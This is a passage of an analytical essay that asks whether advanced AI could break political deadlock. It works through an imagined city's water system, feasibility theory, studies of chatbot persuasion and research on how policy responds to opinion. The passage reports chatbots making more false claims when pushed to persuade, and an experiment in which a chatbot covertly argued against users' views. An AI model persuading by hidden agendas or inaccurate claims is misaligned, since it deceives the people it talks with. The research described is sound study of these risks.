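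The paper mainly concerns wages. If the amount of AI stays the same while it takes over more tasks, wages first rise because cheap intelligence makes workers more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the amount of AI also doubles every six months and AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years, wages rise quickly and then level off. With slower growth in AI and ρ at 0.25, wages dip during those five years, then grow without limit. A fall in wages could create new blockers, since people who have just lost good office jobs may be less willing to pay higher water charges.

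Nobody has measured this value directly for these two sectors, so the figure of −0.67 is based on how easily American manufacturers swap labour for machines. Kording and Marinescu support it with evidence that extra intelligence has brought modest gains so far. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. They also cite Bick, Blandin and Deming, who surveyed American adults in August and November 2024. People who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their time, which averages 1.4 percent across everyone surveyed.

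This is fairly weak evidence for a ceiling. Much stronger systems have since replaced the chatbots of 2024, and gains can be small because firms haven't yet reorganised their work. Kording and Marinescu also cite a report in which only 5 percent of firms had successfully introduced custom AI tools, and suggest this too may be a sign of saturation. But a firm that fails to get a tool into use never finds out how much the tool could have done. Its difficulty seems closer to the obstacles Fukuyama describes than to a shortage of steel.

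The model doesn't include voters, unions or vetoes. Kording and Marinescu mention that institutional inertia slows the adoption of AI, and they list human preferences and governance choices among the things they left out. A shortage of consent also differs from a shortage of materials. A city that runs short of steel can order more, but a council can reject a plan for years and then suddenly approve it, because its members can refuse and can change their minds.

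They do suggest a variation closer to politics. If robots became able to do most physical work, the boundary would be redrawn between a "machine domain" and a "human domain" of tasks that people still do because of high costs or regulation. Consent seems to belong in the human domain however capable machines become, because a machine's vote would not count as a resident's agreement.

### What "politically impossible" means

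People call both a perpetual motion machine and a tax rise in an election year "impossible". In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith try to define feasibility more precisely. Roughly, they call a state of affairs feasible if we could actually bring it about. They propose two tests, one to rule options out altogether and one to compare how feasible different options are.

The tests depend on a distinction between hard and soft constraints, which *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) restates and defends. A hard constraint, such as logic or a law of nature, makes an outcome infeasible. Soft constraints, which include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives, only make it less likely, and people can in principle overcome all of them. Feasibility also changes over time. Someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it fluently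 today, but might after a few years of lessons.

Silva's main example is American healthcare. Britain's public system and Switzerland's private insurance show that better and cheaper arrangements exist, and the United States has the resources to adopt one. Political culture and vested interests stand in the way, but persuasion or political trades could get around them, so Silva counts them as soft constraints. Silva also says that a senator's fear of losing the next election does not affect whether voting for reform is feasible. This definition of feasibility is defensible, but it leaves out that fear, which may be the main obstacle.

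The philosopher David Wiens objects that soft constraints rest on hard limits. Money, time and motivation are finite, so a country that could manage either of two reforms may not manage both. Silva answers that resources belong to particular people. Volunteers with day jobs may have to choose between electoral reform and healthcare, but a senator only has to vote. Wiens's point still matters here, because even if a superintelligence supplied almost unlimited hours of drafting and campaigning, every blocked reform would still compete for time on the same legislative calendar.

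Some obstacles consist only of unwillingness. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) argues that people who cannot bring themselves to do something may still be able to do it. He defines being able to do something as tending to succeed if one tries and doesn't give up. Drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack is possible, but nobody is able to do it in this sense, because trying doesn't help. An uncaring man who will never help his neighbour is able to help her, because he would succeed if he tried. Similarly, a finance minister who has the money for pipes but refuses to spend it is able to spend it.

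Estlund asks whether a theory of justice is mistaken if human nature ensures that nobody will live up to it, and thinks the fault may lie with the people. This is not a forecast, and although Southwood rejects the argument, neither side claims that a reform becomes more likely because people are able to accept it. Estlund calls any institutional proposal that ignores how people will actually behave "worthless", and repeats in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) that the argument defends standards of justice, not practical proposals.

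Estlund makes a side remark that is more useful here. What people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives they face, and changing these can overcome an apparent incapacity. A minister who seems unable to find the money might find it if a lender offered better terms. Estlund also warns that some inducements merely replace one injustice with another, as amputating thieves' hands to end theft would.

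A group can also have everything it needs and still be unable to act. In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) works out what a group can do from what its members can do. Four removal men who have dropped a piano on a child can lift it together because each can lift his share, but if three of them run away, the fourth can't lift it alone.

In her harder case, Lawford-Smith concludes that the German army under Hitler probably lacked the ability to overthrow him, though it had weapons, training and access to him. A soldier who started planning a coup would soon have confided in an informer and died for it, so no soldier could do his part without reckless danger. *Feasibility*, by Zofia Stemplowska, similarly argues that some things people intuitively think a group can do are not feasible for it.

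The soldiers held back partly because none of them knew whom to trust, and better information can sometimes solve that kind of problem. In the water city, where each household leaves the campaign to the others, a trusted system could ask 100,000 households to pledge $10 each and collect the money only if all of them did. They could then act together without anyone's values changing. The soldiers would also have needed secrecy, and a dictator's police could use the same technology to find them.

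### How long a soft constraint can hold

Most of the obstacles in Fukuyama's city are soft, so calling its water system politically impossible means that it is unlikely given what people now believe and what they would lose by it. Both can change. Suppose that the council, the mayor and the finance minister must all approve the pipes in the same year, and that each has a 30 percent chance of agreeing in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that all three agree is then 2.7 percent a year, an average wait of 37 years, which most people would call impossible. If better forecasts and a better compensation plan raised each chance to 60 percent, the yearly chance would be 21.6 percent and the average wait less than five years, even though none of the three would be easy to convince.

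The answer is very different if, as sceptics might assume, the minister has only a 1 percent chance of agreeing in any year and nothing anyone tries can raise it. Doubling the other two chances from 30 to 60 percent then cuts the average wait from about 1,100 years to about 280, so nobody now alive would see the pipes. The minister's refusal still counts as a soft obstacle, because no law of nature requires it. Real approvals also depend on one another, since the same water mafia can threaten all three offices.

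Trying and failing can also do harm. Estlund and Lawford-Smith both discuss a professor who ought to accept a book review and write it, but who will never write it if he accepts. Some philosophers conclude that he should decline so that someone else can write it. A city that will give up halfway through digging up its streets is in a similar position, because unfinished trenches would leave the streets worse than they are now.

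Still, a long history of failure is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems. A city with a 2.7 percent chance of getting pipes each year has a 44 percent chance of still having none after 30 years. So deadlock is quite likely to last decades even where a moderate improvement in the odds would end it within a few years. Past failures came from human efforts alone, so we can't tell from them whether the minister's 1 percent would rise if someone made a much better argument or offer.

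## How well AI persuades people

A better argument might persuade residents who refuse to pay more for water, and perhaps even a minister who refuses to fund the pipes. Researchers have tested something close to persuading the residents by paying tens of thousands of ordinary adults in Britain and the United States to discuss politics with chatbots. These participants had almost nothing to lose by changing their minds, so their reactions are a better guide to Fukuyama's residents than to his minister, unions or water mafias.

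### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured the effect as the difference, in percentage points, between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. If the control group averaged 50 and the others 60, the effect would be 10 points. That could happen if everyone's rating rose by 10 points, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

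Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasive effect of the leading models of spring 2025 at 10.6 points. A chat with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power in a model's main training would add about 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much about 3.2. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stage of training, which shapes how a model answers. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models scored without it, and made one of the smallest models about as persuasive as the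 older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

Models were also more persuasive when told to argue with facts and evidence. Their effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point. Models did worse than 8.3 points when told to appeal to people's moral values or to use deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

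The more persuasive methods also tended to produce more false claims. Across the whole study, 81 percent of the models' factual claims were accurate, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share from 78 to 62 percent. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that ran the study with several universities, suggests that a model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since one model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. An honest AI might still be at some disadvantage because it would have fewer claims to make.

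Combining the best model, training and instructions would shift people's views by about 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared newer chatbots with campaign advertisements. They tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and measured the share who supported a policy, so their percentage points count people who changed sides. One policy would let immigrants living in the United States illegally pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Chatbots raised support for it by 20.3 points, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement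 in an earlier study. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because a typical chat had seven turns and the videos lasted a minute at most.

In these experiments, telling chatbots to use facts did not reliably make them more persuasive. It raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Chatbots were more persuasive when they suggested a concrete action and less persuasive when they focused on rebutting the person. Rebuttal may be linked to less persuasion partly because people who are already resisting give chatbots more to rebut.

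### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Being more persuasive than a short advertisement is fairly easy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 British participants, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

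AI was more persuasive than each of the three groups of skilled people the researchers recruited. The strongest group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The other two groups were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers.

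| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made 54 percent more factual claims, but their one-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans.

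The AI won largely by writing more. Its average reply ran to 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it exactly tied with the coached debaters, who were champions who had studied its methods. The researchers had told the AI to rely on facts, which may not be the best approach for short messages, so it might have done better with different instructions.

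The AI's lead over experts came from speed and ready knowledge. A superintelligence would have plenty of both, but a reader can take in only so many facts, which may limit the marginal returns to intelligence. The experiment found no evidence of a new kind of argument that people find irresistible. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. How strongly they suspected a partner of lying was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made.

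Everyone in the study was persuading a stranger by text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI may not have the same lead over people whom the audience already knows and trusts. In the water city, the union representative has worked beside the utility's employees for years, and they may believe the representative over a better-informed AI.

### Getting people to act

People can agree with a statement without acting on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, on whether AI can also change what people do. The researchers asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind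 the petition. Chatting with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in the two experiments, compared with chatting about something unrelated.

The conversations that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These figures compare only 15 and 8 versions of the conversation, so they could miss a moderate link. But the ranking of methods in the second experiment supports them. Giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight methods for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods.

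The changes in opinion also came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. In the imaginary city, households already want the pipes but each leaves the campaign to its neighbours, so an AI might do more good by getting them to take part than by changing anyone's mind. Even an active public, though, doesn't always get the policy it wants.

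AI was also good at raising small sums. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them give some of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They got participants to give 6.6 pence more than a control group did, while the AI got them to give 21.3 pence more.

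All of these actions required little from participants. The petition experiments included one tedious task, in which people could click on a screen up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3 pence per click. A persuasive chat produced only 2.3 extra clicks, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out the petition on child poverty. This is only one, rather odd measure of effort, but it gives no reason to assume that a 20-point rise in signatures would carry over to going on strike or paying a higher water bill.

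### Most people never start the conversation

The participants in these experiments discussed politics because someone paid them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. The researchers built a chatbot much like the popular commercial ones and gave registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it.

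The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version of the chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income.

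Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation therefore moved people by about half a point, and the covert campaign by about a twentieth of a point. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign by about 1 percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

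The chatbot seldom got a chance to persuade users about basic income. The researchers had chosen the subject because it connects with everyday talk about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the first group had encountered the subject. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of each user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40 percent of the group had still not encountered it.

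Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people with whom the hidden chatbot did argue its side, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot had to keep its remarks short to stay hidden, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users still rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to go on using it.

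An aligned AI would presumably argue openly, so the failure of covert persuasion matters less here than how rarely people raise politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 6 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

Ben Tappin, who worked on several of these studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as on how much it moves each of them. Suppose a conversation raises a resident's support for the water charge by 12 points, and 5 percent of residents are willing to have one. Average support then rises by 0.6 points. An AI twice as persuasive would raise it by 1.2 points, while the original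 AI would raise it by 6 points if half the residents were willing to talk.

A water charge might attract more attention than basic income, because people get a bill and want to know why it has gone up. A city could offer a conversation with every bill, and Amodei's system could phone every household. We don't know how many people would stay on the line for nine minutes.

### How long the effects last

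Several research teams surveyed their participants again later. One of the shortest delays was a week, in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026). In that experiment, 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with either a bot about how Republicans think or another bot about cats and dogs. The chat about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them, but most of the effect had gone a week later. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise social media, and surveyed them again after three weeks. The team that had tested debaters and canvassers did the longest follow-up, in September 2026.

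| Study | Conversation | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | How Republicans think | 1 week | Less than half |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on 19 models | Political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on expert persuaders | Giving to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | None detectable |
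| Hackenburg and colleagues, on expert persuaders | Political issues, with AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on expert persuaders | Political issues, with humans | 5 to 10 months | 5%, too little to distinguish from zero |

In the longest follow-up, AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. AI still did better than the human persuaders, whose effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to be just politeness towards the researchers, so a few people probably did change their minds, though for most the effect of one conversation wore off.

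How long a change of opinion has to last depends on the decision. If residents vote on the pipes next week, their new opinion has to last only a week. But laying the pipes takes years, and public support would have to last as long. Repeated conversations might keep support high, but Hackenburg and colleagues list that as a question researchers still have to test.

### When people distrust the machine

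If a chatbot argues for the pipes, opponents will warn people not to believe it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested such a warning on 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The experiment is unusually relevant to known solutions because the chatbot was defending an expert consensus against popular opinion.

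After three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, 34.4 percent of people who had received no warning about political bias gave up their belief entirely. Others first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources biased against their own party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. Of this group, 22.1 percent gave up the belief, and the average change in opinion was 28 percent smaller than in the group without a warning. They also wrote more and argued back more.

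A warning can work without mentioning political parties. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that the answers may be selective. This warning cut the change in participants' opinions by about half. One of the two experiments was about building denser housing, including in participants' own neighbourhoods, another reform that residents often block. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no further difference, and the warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

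People seem to object more to a hidden motive than to AI itself. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. In the water city, the tanker operators could truthfully tell residents that the council's chatbot works for the council. On these figures, the chatbot would keep between half and three quarters of its effect. But the experiments used short warnings that people saw once, and a long campaign by a trusted politician might reduce the effect more.

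### How far the results extend to a superintelligence

Extending the trend in model size gives one guess at how persuasive a superintelligence could be. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, a model with a million times the computing power of the leading models of spring 2025 would move people by about 20 points instead of 10.6. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models. It could also be too low, since better training has already brought larger gains than size, and a superintelligence might discover methods that nobody has tried. But the researchers also mention theories of communication in which there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

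AI already persuades strangers by text better than human experts do, so a lack of conversational skill is probably not the main obstacle. In Amodei's comparison, an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, more skill would probably add little without more of people's attention and trust. A superintelligence might find ways to gain these. It could wait until a resident has a question about a bill, or help a respected neighbour make the case in person. Such methods are plausible, but none of these experiments tested them.

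No one in these studies was asked to accept a serious loss either. The most anyone could give away was a £4 bonus, whereas a utility worker in the imaginary city stands to lose $5,000 a year and the average tanker operator $80,000.

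## Why a persuaded public may not remove a blocker

A tanker operator could be fully convinced that piped water would make the city better off and still fight the pipes, because they would cost the business $80,000 a year. A more persuasive chatbot wouldn't change that loss. Persuasion therefore usually has to work on someone else, such as the voters who elect the council or the officials who could approve the pipes over the operators' objections. But the council may keep its policy even after voters change their minds, and officials may accept the evidence and still not act on it.

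### Blockers who have made no mistake

Persuasion alone may sometimes remove a blocker, because some blockers are wrong about their own interests. Businesses in Taiwan and Turkey that opposed freer trade and later defended it may have made this mistake. Similarly, a tanker operator might not realise that outlying districts would need tankers for years after the centre had pipes. An honest forecast could win that operator over, but it would harden the opposition of anyone who had underestimated how much they would lose.

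Moral appeals may work on others. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), by Peter Enns, quotes the political scientist Martin Gilens, who concluded from earlier research that for most people "politics is not about the pursuit of individual gain." So some utility workers might support the pipes for the sake of children who fall ill from dirty water, even if the pipes left the workers themselves worse off. But most policies affect most people only slightly, or in ways that are hard to foresee, which makes it easy to follow one's conscience. It is harder when the loss is as large and easy to foresee as $80,000 a year. A moral appeal would also have to persuade nearly every operator, since one fleet owner with armed men could stop the work even after the other 499 had relented.

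People who resist arguments can still give way if they fear exposure. A councillor who takes money from the operators might stop objecting after learning that an AI had matched the payments to the votes and that a newspaper was about to print the result. This is hardly persuasion, because the councillor's opinion of the pipes hasn't changed. The threat works only if voters or a court would punish the councillor.

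### How closely policy follows public opinion

The best-known study of whether the American government does what ordinary people want found that it mostly doesn't. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 on whether people favoured a policy change. They estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income range and among the affluent, meaning people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

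Bashir (2015) reprints the study's main result in a critique of it. A higher number means the chance of adoption rises more steeply with support.

| Whose support | On its own | Allowing for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" and get what they want only when more powerful people want it too. If that were true everywhere, an AI could persuade a million households to support the pipes and achieve nothing unless it also persuaded the well-off.

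The two income groups wanted nearly the same things, which is a problem for this conclusion. Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6 percent of the policies. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the affluent won 98 and the middle 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The affluent had a clearer advantage in getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only they favoured, compared with 26 percent of those that only the middle favoured.

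Bashir makes the same count and adds that the 2014 model explains less than a tenth of the variation in what the government did. He also simulated a system in which middle-income people had real influence, and reported that Gilens and Page's method would often miss that influence. This part of the critique is weak, because the simulation discarded about 95 percent of the datasets it generated, and those it kept were unusually likely to show no influence. The method misses the influence in fewer than 1 percent of trials once that filter is removed, along with a second step that shrank the influence Bashir had built in. The count of wins and losses doesn't depend on the simulation.

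Enns raised a different objection in 2015. Suppose 72 percent of middle-income people and 60 percent of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52 and 40 percent want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on both policies, but both put schools first. A government that listened only to the affluent would still act first on what the middle wanted most. Enns calls this coincidental representation. Gilens replied that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns answered that this gap came from about 5 percent of the data, and that treating the middle equally would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

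Under coincidental representation, the government follows only the affluent, and ordinary people get the policies they want when the affluent happen to want the same ones. Ordinary people may be content with the results, but persuading them to want different policies would not change what the government does.

### A statistical trap

In earlier work, Gilens looked only at policies on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 points, which seems the natural way to find out whose opinion counts. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that this choice created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears in the combined data.

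Suppose, for example, that more support from the poor always makes a policy more likely to pass, but that policies more popular with the rich than with the poor start with a 25-point advantage for some other reason.

| Type of policy | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The rich like it more | 20% | 35% |
| The rich like it more | 40% | 45% |
| The poor like it more | 60% | 30% |
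| The poor like it more | 80% | 40% |

Within each type, a 20-point rise in support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. But the best-fit line through all four rows is exactly flat, so a researcher who did not separate the two types would conclude that the government ignores the poor.

In the real data, when Enns allowed for which group liked a policy more, the estimated response to the poorest group rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the response to the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. Enns also created artificial data in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method wrongly showed almost no influence for the poor.

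This doesn't prove that the two groups have equal influence. In another simulation, Enns gave the affluent all the influence, and the corrected method still found that policy responded to the poor, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. Enns concludes that researchers can't separate the two groups' influence using these data. The 2014 study used another method, which corrected for errors shared by both groups' survey estimates, but Enns finds that its result depends heavily on the size of those errors, which nobody knows. In these data, though, support among the public as a whole predicts policy about as well as the positions of business groups do.

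The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog exchange with Enns called *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), doubted that this changes the political conclusion much, because policies that the affluent like more than others do are still more likely to pass. Enns replied that this is not clearly an advantage. In 1986, a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, had the support of 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor. If the greater support among the affluent helped such a cut pass, most affluent people would have been on the losing side.

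Both men agree that the surveys provide no evidence about the very rich. Enns puts the 90th percentile at a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. The owner of a large tanker fleet would be far richer, and may influence a council in ways that no opinion survey would detect.

### What a change in opinion might be worth

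Public opinion probably matters in the United States, but these figures suggest that shifting it has a modest effect. The government adopted about a third of the proposed changes. On Enns's corrected estimate, if support among the poor rose from 50 to 60 percent, a typical proposal's chance of adoption would rise from 33 to about 36 percent. This rough calculation assumes that support helps cause adoption, which the surveys can't establish. Politicians may also adopt a policy and persuade the public to like it.

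Policy changes often fail even with overwhelming public support. Bashir found that when at least 80 percent of middle-income people wanted a change, they got it 47 percent of the time. The affluent did only slightly better, at 52 percent. Much of what stops reform is therefore something other than richer people getting their way, and may include the vetoes and crowded legislative calendars that make any law hard to pass.

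The surveys also cover only proposals prominent enough to be asked about. A mayor who wants to keep handing out tanker water, for example, may never let the pipes come to a vote. On the other hand, the survey questions were national, whereas a majority can directly decide a local referendum on a bond to pay for pipes. An AI that persuaded a few percent of voters before a close referendum could change the outcome.

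### Officials who accept the evidence

An AI could also try to persuade officials directly. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and they changed their beliefs in response. In one experiment, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the share of municipalities that sent such letters by 10 percentage points.

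That is a good result for one briefing, and it suggests that some politicians do care about evidence. But the letters cost little, bring in money and threaten nobody's job, and in most municipalities the briefing still made no difference. An official who has to find the money for a water system and overcome a union's opposition has many more reasons to do nothing.

Cities don't always act even on evidence they helped to produce. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested small changes to how they communicated with residents. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they adopted. Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the letter or message in question. Cities adopted 67 percent of the changes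 to existing communications, but only 12 percent of those that required a new one.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos blame much of this on inertia. Once a trial of a new letter ended, somebody had to make sending it part of the office's routine, and often nobody did. A capable AI might be especially useful here, because nobody is resisting the change and what remains is mostly work. If the city authorized it, the AI could draft the letters, choose the recipients and send them every month. It would help less with a finance minister who has read and believes the report on the pipes but would rather spend the money on something else.

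### When the other side has AI too

The tanker operators can use AI as well. When both sides are equally persuasive, the blocker usually has the advantage. The operators only need the council to put off approving the pipes, and they can often achieve that by raising doubts about the cost.

Whether AI favours the richer side depends on who can use it and whether it multiplies each side's spending or gives both sides the same fixed amount of help. Suppose that households can raise $20,000 for a campaign and the operators $1 million, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The households then have a 2 percent chance. If AI makes every dollar ten times as effective for both sides, their chance stays at 2 percent. If AI gives each side the first $200,000 worth of research, drafting and legal advice free, the households' chance rises to about 15 percent, because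 they had almost none of this help before. If only the operators can afford a system that makes their money ten times as effective, the households' chance falls to 0.2 percent.

A free or cheap AI assistant that everyone can use should therefore help the poorer side most. The poorer side gains less if the best systems are expensive, or if winning depends on things that AI doesn't make easier to get, such as a private dinner with the mayor.

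There is much less research on AI as a lobbyist than on how it persuades voters. In a field experiment in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. The reply rate for the AI's letters was less than two percentage points lower. This doesn't show that AI can persuade a legislator, because legislators can reply to a letter without changing how they vote. But it suggests that a lobbyist could pass off machine-written letters as mail from voters. Legislators who learn this may stop trusting such letters, which would hurt households more than operators, who can telephone the mayor.

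Opponents could also try to influence the AI systems that other people rely on. The political economist Andrew Hall reports in *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026) that AI models in Japan recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read plenty of material on the party's own website but little from established newspapers. The tanker operators could exploit the same weakness by publishing a lot of freely accessible material about the dangers of piped water.

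### The silent majority

The best case for persuasion starts from the possibility that most people already want the reform but hide it, so few minds would need to change. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people weigh what they really think against the risk of saying it, and that this risk falls as more people speak up. Under a harsh government, almost everyone may appear loyal while privately wanting it gone.

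Kuran's explanation of sudden revolutions can be adapted to a street where an armed gang sells the water. Ten residents want pipes, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. For the first resident that number is 0, and for the other nine it is 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first speaks, but nobody will follow just one person, so the other nine stay silent. If one of the two residents waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and will follow just one, that resident speaks too. Two have now spoken, so the other resident who was waiting for two joins them, then the one waiting for three, and so on until all ten have spoken.

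Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's Communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Nobody could see how close people were to speaking up, and many didn't know what their neighbours privately thought. Opinion on the street in the example hardly changes, so a study of average attitudes just before people began speaking up would find almost no effect of persuasion.

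Amodei thinks an AI modelled on Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist, could help dissidents create common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. He argues that repressive governments survive by denying people this knowledge. Popović's movement was good at creating it. In one prank, activists painted Milošević's face on a barrel, left it on a Belgrade shopping street and invited passers-by to hit it with a bat. People queued to do so, and everyone watching could see how many others despised him. An AI adviser might work out which joke or small act of defiance would succeed in a particular town, and how to keep the risk low for those who went first.

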